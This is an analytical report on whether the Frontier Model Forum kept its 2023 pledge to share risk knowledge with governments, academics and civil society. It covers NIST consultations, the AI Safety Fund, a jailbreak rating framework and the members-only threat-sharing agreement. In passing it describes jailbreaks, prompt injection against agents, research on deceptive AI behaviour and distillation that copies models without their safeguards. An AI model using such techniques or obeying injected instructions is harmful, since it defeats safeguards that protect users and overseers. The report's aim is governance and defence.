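# The Frontier Model Forum's pledge to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society

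## What the Forum promised in 2023 and who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit that works on safety practices for the most capable AI models. The companies that build those models fund and oversee it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The third of its four founding objectives was to share knowledge about risks with other companies, policymakers, academics and civil society (charities, campaign groups and other bodies that are neither state nor business).

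A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Because that label moves with the technology, lawmakers have tied it to a measurable amount of computation. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York.

The Forum has used two definitions of its own for "frontier model". In 2023 the founders meant models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company somewhat behind the leader can therefore be a member, and the Forum says it made the definition broad so that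 more organisations could contribute.

In July 2023 governments were still working out what to ask of these companies. The four founders had signed voluntary commitments at the White House earlier that year, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The G7 countries had opened talks on AI, called the Hiroshima process. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, after the Forum's launch. The founders were promising to share knowledge with governments that had few specialists to receive it, which may explain some of the vagueness in their promise.

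### The wording of the pledge

The companies published one joint text, which Anthropic (2023) issued as a press release and Google posted on its blog as *Frontier Model Forum*. The third of its four objectives was "collaborating with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies" in order "to share knowledge about trust and safety risks". The other three were to advance AI safety research, to identify best practices while helping the public understand the technology, and to support applications to large social problems such as climate change and cancer.

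The founders summarised this objective differently at the top of the same document, where they said the Forum would share knowledge with policymakers, academics, civil society "and others" to advance responsible AI development. This summary doesn't mention risks, and it treats the outsiders as recipients of knowledge rather than collaborators. A company could satisfy it by publishing a guide to good practice, whereas the fuller wording requires joint work on risk. The fuller wording is listed under the core objectives and is the better text to hold the Forum to, although the founders returned to the looser version three months later in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

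Neither version explains how the sharing would happen. For that, the reader has to go further down the announcement, where Anthropic and the other founders made several more concrete undertakings:

- As part of its first year's work the Forum would "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". It would follow the cybersecurity practice of responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing.
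- "In the coming weeks" the founders planned to consult civil society and governments on the design of the Forum and on ways to collaborate.
- Over the coming months the Forum would set up an advisory board, "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", to help guide its strategy and priorities.
- The Forum would welcome the chance to support the G7's Hiroshima process, the Trade and Technology Council that the United States and the EU run together, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in its work on the risks and social effects of AI and on standards for it.
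- It would explore ways to collaborate with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, and with MLCommons, a consortium best known for AI benchmarks.

The founders also promised a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what a model can do. They listed it under research, but it would also have shared knowledge with academics.

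Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The Forum "will establish" the mechanisms and the board, but the founders only "plan to consult". The Forum also "will explore ways to collaborate" with the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which is vague enough that it would be hard to break. The mechanisms, the consultation and the advisory board are the most important commitments, and the only ones with a date, though a loose one.

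The list of recipients also changes between the third objective and the work plan. The objective names academics and civil society, but the matching item in the plan is headed "Facilitating information sharing among companies and governments", and it covers them only if they count as "relevant stakeholders", a phrase the founders left undefined. The plan does name them in its item on best practices, which the Forum was to promote "among industry, governments, civil society, and academia". So all four groups were to hear about good practice, while information about risks would pass mainly between companies and governments. The third objective was also about risks, yet it put all four groups on the same footing. Limiting who receives information is sensible in some cases, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon.

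The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, describes the Forum's founding mandate as a trusted and secure mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government". By the Forum's own account, then, civil society was always among the intended parties, though the description doesn't mention academia.

Two early changes suggested less openness to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's first website repeated much of the launch announcement but promised consultation on the Forum's "work" instead of its "design". Outsiders consulted on the design could have commented before the founders settled the charter, governance and funding, which consultation on the work takes as given. The new wording could have been a copy-editor's choice, and one word is weak evidence of intent. The second change, in October 2023, was more substantial. The Forum was by then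 developing a disclosure process through which "frontier AI labs can share information" about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and it did not mention governments as participants.

### From four objectives to three mandates

By August 2024, when the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update, its mission had three parts: best practices, scientific research and information-sharing. It no longer included support for socially useful applications. The third objective is now what the Forum calls its third core mandate, which is to facilitate information-sharing on how to keep frontier models safe and secure "among government, academia, civil society and industry".

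The Forum still lists all four groups as recipients, but the verb has changed. Collaborating to share knowledge implies that the Forum has knowledge to give, whereas it could facilitate sharing just by arranging for others to talk. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum said that member firms share lessons with one another and that it then draws on those lessons to inform others, "from the broader public to AI safety standards bodies". Outsiders come last in this sequence, and what they receive depends on what the firms agree to pass on.

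As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's home page still listed core objectives next to the three mandates, but the Forum had split the original third objective in two. "Collaborating across sectors" covers work with academia, civil society, industry and government on solutions to public safety and security risks, while "Information-Sharing" doesn't specify any recipients. This is probably loose drafting, since the mandate on the same page does specify them.

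The subject matter changed more than the recipients did. The founders did not define "trust and safety risks", but technology companies usually use "trust and safety" as the name for teams that deal with abuse of a service, such as fraud, harassment, hate speech, disinformation and sexual exploitation of children. The rest of the 2023 text was also broad, referring to a "wide range of potential risks" and aiming to help the public understand the impact of AI. By September 2024, the focus in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* had become risks to "public safety and critical infrastructure". The current version of that page gives the primary focus as significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

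That leaves out most of a trust and safety team's daily work. It also leaves out discrimination, privacy, the effects of chatbots on their users and the effects of AI on work, which many academics and civil society groups study. The exclusion is not total, because the Forum writes that it focuses "primarily" on the severe risks, and it counts some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour among them. Synthetic content was also one of the topics in the November 2025 grants of the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the founding companies set up with philanthropic donors. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum also requires each member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal risks".

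The narrower focus is reasonable because developers know things about the weapons-related abilities of their models that almost nobody else can find out, while researchers can study bias or disinformation to some extent by using the products. A small organisation might well concentrate on what only its members can supply. But this knowledge is also the hardest to publish. In a March 2025 brief on tests of biological risk, the Forum sorted results into those fit for the public, those for trusted expert networks only, and those that should stay private. The Forum would have faced this problem much less often if it had promised to share knowledge about fraud or harassment.

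### Members, board and director

Academics and civil society groups cannot join the Forum. In 2023 the founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute. The current criteria are more detailed. A member must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and show that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life, in a process that can delay or suspend a release. It must support AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of societal impact. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

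The duty to publish guidelines matters for the third objective because it makes some knowledge public regardless of what the Forum itself does. How much becomes public depends on how detailed the guidelines are, and the criteria set no minimum.

In June 2026 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American firms. The membership appears not to have changed after that, since the dated news items on the Forum's site show no admission after Amazon and Meta. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would reportedly write rules on pre-release testing, on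 how companies report safety incidents and on how outside auditors are certified. That would overlap with the Forum's mandate on best practices and standards.

An operating board of company representatives oversees the Forum. In its annual report of December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed six people, one from each member firm:

| Company | Board member | Position at the company |
|---|---|---|
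| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

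Four of the six work in policy, public affairs or global affairs, and none has the title of research scientist. This is a natural choice for an organisation that intends to talk to governments, and the companies' technical staff take part through the Forum's expert working groups. But people in such posts also represent their employers' interests to governments, and they decide the Forum's priorities with no outsider among them. The advisory board was meant to bring in outsiders, but the Forum's current account of its governance does not mention one.

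The executive director, Chris Meserole, comes from outside the member firms. Before the founders appointed him in October 2023, he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He was also a fellow in its foreign policy programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Executive Director, Frontier Model Forum*, which describes him as an expert on AI safety and international governance. His background is in policy research, the field that the third objective was meant to reach, but he works under a board of company employees.

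### What would count as keeping the pledge

The founders attached no numerical targets, reporting duty or penalty for neglect to the third objective, but its wording is specific enough to check against what happened.

The Forum's founders named four groups of recipients, so sharing knowledge only with companies would reach just one of them. They specified knowledge about risks, so a finding about what a model can do, or how its safeguards fail, counts for more than general advice on good practice. They also promised secure mechanisms for sharing that would include governments and other stakeholders, and a public library of tests, so it matters whether outsiders got regular access to either or only occasional publications and events. And they offered outsiders some influence over the Forum itself, through consultation on its design and a board to guide its strategy. A policymaker or academic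 who only receives a finished report gains knowledge but has no say in which risks the Forum studies or what its members withhold.

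## Public work with governments, summits, academics and civil society

The Frontier Model Forum reaches outsiders mainly by publishing. By September 2026 its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Anyone can learn from these, but people who read a finished brief had no influence on it. The Forum sometimes did more than publish, answering governments' requests for advice, consulting outside scientists, paying for research and, in late 2026, inviting public comments on one of its documents.

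### Advice to US agencies

In February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used the consortium to work with outside organisations. Membership gave the Forum access to officials, but it doesn't show what knowledge they exchanged.

The Forum's written responses to consultations are better evidence. It had published five by September 2026. All five went to the US government, four to NIST and one to the White House. The Forum also spoke at a NIST workshop that May and testified to Congress in June. Its list covers only published comments, so it may have contributed in other ways to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or worked with Britain's safety institute.

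None of the five responses contains a test result from a member firm's model. The Forum gave the agencies its judgement on methods and priorities, which is useful to officials writing guidance but is less than the companies know about risks.

The first response is the easiest to check for influence because NIST later revised the text. In July 2024, NIST published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), voluntary guidelines on stopping people from using powerful models to do deliberate harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) replied in September with some praise and four main requests. NIST published a second draft (2025) the following January.

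| The Forum's request | NIST's first draft | NIST's second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify whether the guidance takes a "marginal risk" approach | Tells developers to compare a model with alternative tools, without using the term | Adopts the term and applies the whole document to marginal risk |
| Explain what counts as relevant outside expertise | Suggests "external experts with relevant expertise" | Still refers to "relevant experts" in the main text, without specifying qualifications |
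| Put more weight on the dangers of disclosure | Asks developers to publish what they can without endangering the public | Keeps that limit, and adds that a developer may share sensitive documentation only with, for example, national security authorities |
| Distinguish models from the systems built on them | Focuses mainly on models | Has no glossary entry for "system", but suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a product |

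Marginal risk is the extra danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The Forum gave the example of a search engine, which can also retrieve dangerous information, so the useful question is how much more help an AI system gives. The Forum accepted that this test suits some harms better than others, and wrote in a footnote that absolute risk may be the better measure for bias, where it matters whether a system is biased at all, not only whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

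The approach also has a weakness that the Forum did not discuss. NIST counts existing models among the alternatives, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. A series of models could each pass by adding only a little danger, even if together they added a lot. Developers therefore have a commercial interest in the marginal test as well as a scientific argument for it.

NIST moved towards the Forum's position on marginal risk and disclosure, and partly on systems, but it is much less clear that the Forum caused any of these changes. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the Center's earlier feedback, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open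 AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The endnotes to the main text of the second draft do not cite the Forum.

NIST also made some changes that the Forum had not asked for in its letter. In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on outside red teams (people who try to defeat a model's safeguards) that were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. In the second draft, it made independence one of several factors to consider, which is easier for companies to satisfy. Most likely, the Forum added support for changes that others also supported, above all on marginal risk. The text may still change, since Werner (2024) still called it a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

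The second response, in December 2024, concerned AI models built for chemistry and biology. Because the Forum works on general-purpose models, its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) focused on the use of the two kinds together. The Forum asked for research on which combinations of models could plausibly help someone cause harm, how to test for that, and which stages of such an effort a general-purpose model could assist. It also asked NIST to explore whether the Department of Energy could share lessons from its own testing of scientific models.

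This was mostly a list of open questions, and the Forum acknowledged that experts had done very little work on how such models interact. Such a list is of some use to an agency deciding what to fund. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) has the same date, so the institute also had advice from academics who specialise in biological threats.

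The Forum wrote that governments' safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, including how much to tell the public. Three months later it published its own three-tier scheme for sharing biological results, which reflected preliminary thinking among the member firms. This was compatible with a role for the institutes, since the firms were entitled to make a first proposal, but whoever makes it usually has a good deal of influence over the final norm.

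By March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asked the government to fund the science of measuring what AI models can do, to lead on international standards and to keep testing models for national security risks. It also asked for test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories and closer coordination with foreign bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

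The Forum argued for government testing on the grounds that officials hold intelligence about weapons that companies lack. Companies, in turn, know their own models, so neither side can assess the danger well alone. This is the clearest argument in the five responses for sharing knowledge in both directions. However, the Forum had voluntary testing in mind, so any company could decline.

Many others responded to the same request. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, along with think tanks, the research organisation MITRE and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group. Because these three member firms submitted their own views to the White House, it is even harder to attribute any later policy to the Forum.

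The Forum made its most ambitious request in September 2025, when NIST was preparing a standard on how to test and evaluate AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued that general-purpose models needed separate guidance. It compared them with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its testers know what to check. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be able to do, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it.

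The Forum suggested that NIST put the separate guidance in an appendix and draw on practices documented in four of the Forum's technical reports. Those reports cover frontier AI frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum also proposed that NIST contribute the resulting guidance to the committee that writes international AI standards for ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies. If both steps succeeded, practices that the largest developers had developed among themselves could become the starting point for a worldwide standard.

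There is a good case for involving the companies, because they have run more of these tests than anyone else and a standard written without them might require things that don't work. But they would also be helping to write the test they have to pass, so it matters who else comments. The Forum wrote on 12 September, the last day on which NIST promised to consider comments for its first public draft. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, commented on the same outline that day in its *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). NIST could therefore weigh the developers' advice against that of groups representing people affected by AI systems.

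The fifth response concerned AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. It went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) described four concerns: agents that take harmful actions, agents that leak private data, attackers who tamper with a model during training, and careless set-up that gives an agent too much access. It called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, "a currently unsolved weakness" of large language models. The Forum deserves credit for telling a government agency so plainly about a flaw in its members' products.

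The Forum asked for research and guidance in five areas, including how to limit an agent's access to tools, how several agents can work together securely, and how to measure resistance to prompt injection. It supported its points largely with links to material that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had already published, so officials got a convenient summary but could have found most of the evidence themselves.

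In May 2026, CAISI published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices need adapting. The Forum was one of many respondents that had made both points. Amazon and Microsoft also filed separately. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), they were among the many respondents who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. The Forum did not address that question and put more emphasis on the limits of traditional security. On this subject, the agency learned more about what the firms wanted from their own filings than from the Forum's.

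### Summits

Governments held international AI summits at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The Forum announced its executive director a week before the Bletchley summit and announced that Amazon and Meta had joined the day before the Seoul summit. It published an update on information-sharing the day the New Delhi summit opened. The timing may have been planned or coincidental. None of the items in the Forum's news list has a summit in its title, though the Forum or its staff could have taken part without announcing it.

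Of the summits, Paris is the best documented. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* describes a side event there in February 2025, called "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". The panellists discussed what a frontier AI framework should contain, open questions about its design, and how to bring countries' standards closer together. A few days earlier, the Forum had published a brief on one of those design questions, the thresholds at which a company should take extra precautions.

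The Forum names ten panellists but not their employers, so readers can't tell how many came from member firms. If all of them did, the panel was company staff presenting their own frameworks, with no independent critics to test them. The Forum also reports no conclusions from the event or changes that followed it. The event probably helped some policymakers understand the frameworks, but it had no visible effect on policy.

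### Scientists and the AI Safety Fund

The Forum has worked more closely with scientists. Its biosafety group held what the Forum calls bi-monthly meetings, where experts from inside and outside the member firms discussed how people might misuse a model, how to test for this, and which safeguards to use. These discussions helped inform three briefs between December 2024 and May 2025, on types of biological test, sharing results, and when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

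These meetings gave outside specialists a chance to influence the Forum's thinking before it published, but the final positions were still the companies' own. The Forum presented the brief on sharing results as the thinking of its member firms, and the one on thresholds as an emerging industry consensus. The Forum doesn't identify the outside experts or say where they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether their advice changed anything.

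The Forum describes its work on cyber risks in a similar way. In *AI-Cyber Workstream*, it says that it combines insights from academia, industry and government, but it names no outside participants. The list omits civil society, which is easier to defend in a technical field like cybersecurity than in a discussion of how much risk the public should accept, which is partly what the biosafety thresholds are about.

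The largest benefit to academics has been research money from the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023. Its donors were the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum says the fund totals $12 million.

The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, nearly twice the Forum's own operating revenue of $5 million for 2024 and 2025 combined.

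The executive director's letter in the same annual report gives a higher figure of "more than $10m" allocated through the partnership with the fund. The two rounds total $9.2 million, about $0.8 million short of that. The Forum doesn't break the figure down, but the difference could include direct funding to grantees, which it mentions in addition to its support for the fund, or the grants for biological risks that appear in its news list in June 2025, between the two rounds. "Allocated" might also cover money that the fund had set aside but not yet awarded. The safer figure for what the two rounds paid out is $9.2 million.

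The fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first, but in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now administers grants for research into the risks of their products. The Forum didn't arrange this, but it could have looked for another independent manager. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. That may be efficient, but it leaves less room for researchers who think the Forum has picked the wrong problems.

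One grant shows that outsiders can still gain a great deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its funding to develop the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 expert-checked questions about practical problems in virus research, many of which rely on original photographs and microscope images. It is meant to assess whether a model can give the kind of hands-on help that would otherwise require an experienced virologist.

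The Frontier Model Forum reports that the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology. That makes it more useful than a published summary of a company's results, because a regulator can run the questions on any model instead of relying on the developer's account. It also reduces the concern about who paid for the work, since someone else could run the test and expose a flattering result. Access is narrower than in the public library of tests that the founders promised in 2023. This is reasonable because the questions could be misused, and they would stop working as a test if they were included in models' training data.

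Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, built a similar collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. By December 2025 outsiders could use the virology test, but Nemesys had not yet released its prompts, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

### The jailbreak framework and its comment period

In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which outsiders could comment on. It presents a common method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a repeatable way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, in this case help with a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks produce little of practical value and others could be dangerous, and without a shared scale two companies might rate the same one quite differently.

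The method scores a jailbreak on how much extra ability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily someone could find it and how easily they could put it to use, then combines the four scores. The Forum intends to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. This matters because the scale would not solve the problem if its ratings depended on who applied it.

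The framework could help policymakers and independent researchers interpret companies' reports, though it doesn't provide access to them. A researcher who finds a flaw could use terms the company already accepts to argue that it is serious, and an official could compare reports from several firms.

Security experts from the member companies wrote the framework, and the Forum published it as version 1.0. The Forum asked outside experts and organisations to send comments by 21 December 2026. It will review them "in consultation with our members" and use what it considers relevant in an updated version, so the companies that wrote the framework will help decide which suggestions to accept. The Forum has not promised to publish the comments or to explain why it rejects any.

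NIST handled its misuse guidelines more openly. It asked for comments on a draft, warned that all of them were subject to release under freedom of information law, and published a list of the main changes. NIST also kept the final decision, but it was not one of the companies the guidelines were for. The Forum could do much the same without giving up control by publishing the comments it receives, with a short reply to each, when it issues the next version.

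## The confidential exchange between companies

The Forum also runs a private channel through which member firms warn one another about dangers in their models. In March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to use the channel. It linked the agreement to its founding promise of trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and others, but only member firms can take part.

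### What the agreement covers

The firms can exchange three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might pass on the technical traces that a group of attackers left behind.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A firm might warn the others that its new model can help someone develop a biological weapon.

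Competitors can also learn from a warning of this last kind how good the new model is, so firms have a commercial reason to withhold it. The agreement permits sharing but does not require it, so a firm could keep quiet about its own failures while learning from everyone else's.

The Forum spent about a year working out the exchange's scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. One problem was intellectual property, since a collection of jailbreaks or test questions is valuable and a rival could use it to improve its products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. For example, a recipient may use what it learns to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to improve its model's general capabilities.

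It is hard to say how well these limits hold, because the full agreement isn't public. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* made this point and could not tell how anyone would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The commenter thought a private channel could still be useful, since company lawyers may let researchers tell other laboratories things the lawyers would never let them publish.

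### What the firms have shared

Before the signing, the Forum tested the idea by alerting researchers at the other firms to several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. These are the only specific cases the Forum has named, and both involved material the companies made public anyway.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how the agreement was being implemented and used were still unclear. The Forum partly answered this the following February in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reporting that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said it had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on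 "dual-use" prompts, questions in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either legitimate or harmful work.

The Forum did not say how many warnings firms had exchanged or when, and it gave no example of a flaw that one firm fixed because another had reported it. In its May 2026 brief, it mentioned "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but described none. Firms probably do use the channel, since the Forum is specific about the types of material exchanged, but its description would fit either frequent exchanges or a handful of messages. The Forum could publish an annual count without helping an attacker.

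In the February update the Forum also said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build other secure routes among industry, governments and relevant stakeholders "as needed". By May it was still "working to expand" the exchange to other companies and to "explore" sharing with government partners. By September 2026 it had not announced an expansion to other companies or any sharing with governments.

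O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They questioned how far the Forum would share companies' test results and noted that companies outside it might miss the warnings. The agreement has since let members exchange findings about dangerous capabilities through the Forum if they choose to. Companies outside the Forum could still miss warnings, even though a jailbreak that works on another company's model may also work on theirs. In August 2026, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* pointed out that SpaceXAI was not a member and that no start-up or smaller company was either.

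### Antitrust law and the copying of models

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, because companies that exchange plans or prices can end up colluding. These restrictions have affected the Forum's work on adversarial distillation, in which someone sends a large number of questions to a competitor's stronger model and, without permission, trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats this as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

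US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two firms and the Forum declined to comment.

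Pooling information makes sense here because the copiers spread their requests around. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described the methods of six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies explain that the copiers divide their operations among several providers and routes so that no single company sees the whole campaign. They allowed anyone to circulate the advisory, which gave the public an account of these campaigns that the Forum's channel had not.

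The firms' cooperation was also limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified to Congress in June 2026 that members had "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security, which quotes this testimony, goes further, saying that US companies are not working together to stop distillation. Both accounts can be true if the firms compared signs of copying but agreed on no joint response.

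The lawyers have some reason for caution. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress passed a similar protection the next year. But that law deals with traditional cybersecurity. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that the agencies' statement did not cover information that reveals business details or could affect prices. Catching a distillation campaign may require firms to compare large amounts of user data. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and a company that asks them for an opinion may wait months.

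A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that cooperate in good faith to counter listed AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A company would have to prove that it qualified for this protection. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google as a supporter. Just Security's contributors, who helped to shape the bill, also support it.

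The bill would also protect firms that coordinate delays in developing or releasing models, if they notify the Justice Department first. This is much more contentious than sharing a jailbreak, because companies that jointly hold back products may also be protecting their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called a bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November 2026, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* were still debating whether safety cooperation needs special treatment.

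Antitrust law reasonably explains some of the silence between companies, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of governments and academics from the channel. The law exists to stop competitors from colluding, and a company that tells a safety institute about a flaw in its own model is not doing that.

### Who should see dangerous test results

Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum published its three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) allocates the information as follows:

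| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and outside facilitators | Detailed methods, and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for protecting against the risk, including government agencies "when appropriate" | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

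The tiers are defaults. A company would normally name the model it tested, for instance, but not if the results revealed a flaw that could seriously increase biological risk. It could share a specific vulnerability more widely after repairing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

The argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from test reports. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous task is close to a set of instructions. Even a vague report can draw attention to a method that nobody had considered, which the Forum calls an attention hazard. But outsiders can't check a result without seeing the methods. The Forum acknowledges that some experts want more disclosure when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since that claim is often the reason for releasing the model. Many experts also wanted companies to publish the techniques they use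 to bring out a model's full abilities during a test, but the Forum found too little agreement to put these techniques in the public tier.

Some of the secrecy protects business rather than public safety. The Forum cites both "proprietary concerns" and the risk of misuse as reasons to keep training data private.

More basically, sharing information with a government agency or a vetted researcher is different from making it public. The Forum accepts this in its own scheme, which places agencies and trusted researchers in the middle tier and sometimes allows agencies into the private one. Yet the agreement it announced ten days later included neither group. The danger of helping attackers can't explain their exclusion, because the Forum had just named both groups as suitable recipients for much of the same kind of material.

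Companies have other reasons to hesitate. In June 2026, Meserole asked for clearer rules on when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Companies may also fear that a regulator will use a candid report against them. These are real obstacles, but an agreement with an agency could address them through rules on confidentiality and permitted use, much like the rules the firms agreed among themselves.

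### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specified kind of event, usually because the law requires it. In incident response, the affected company leads the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

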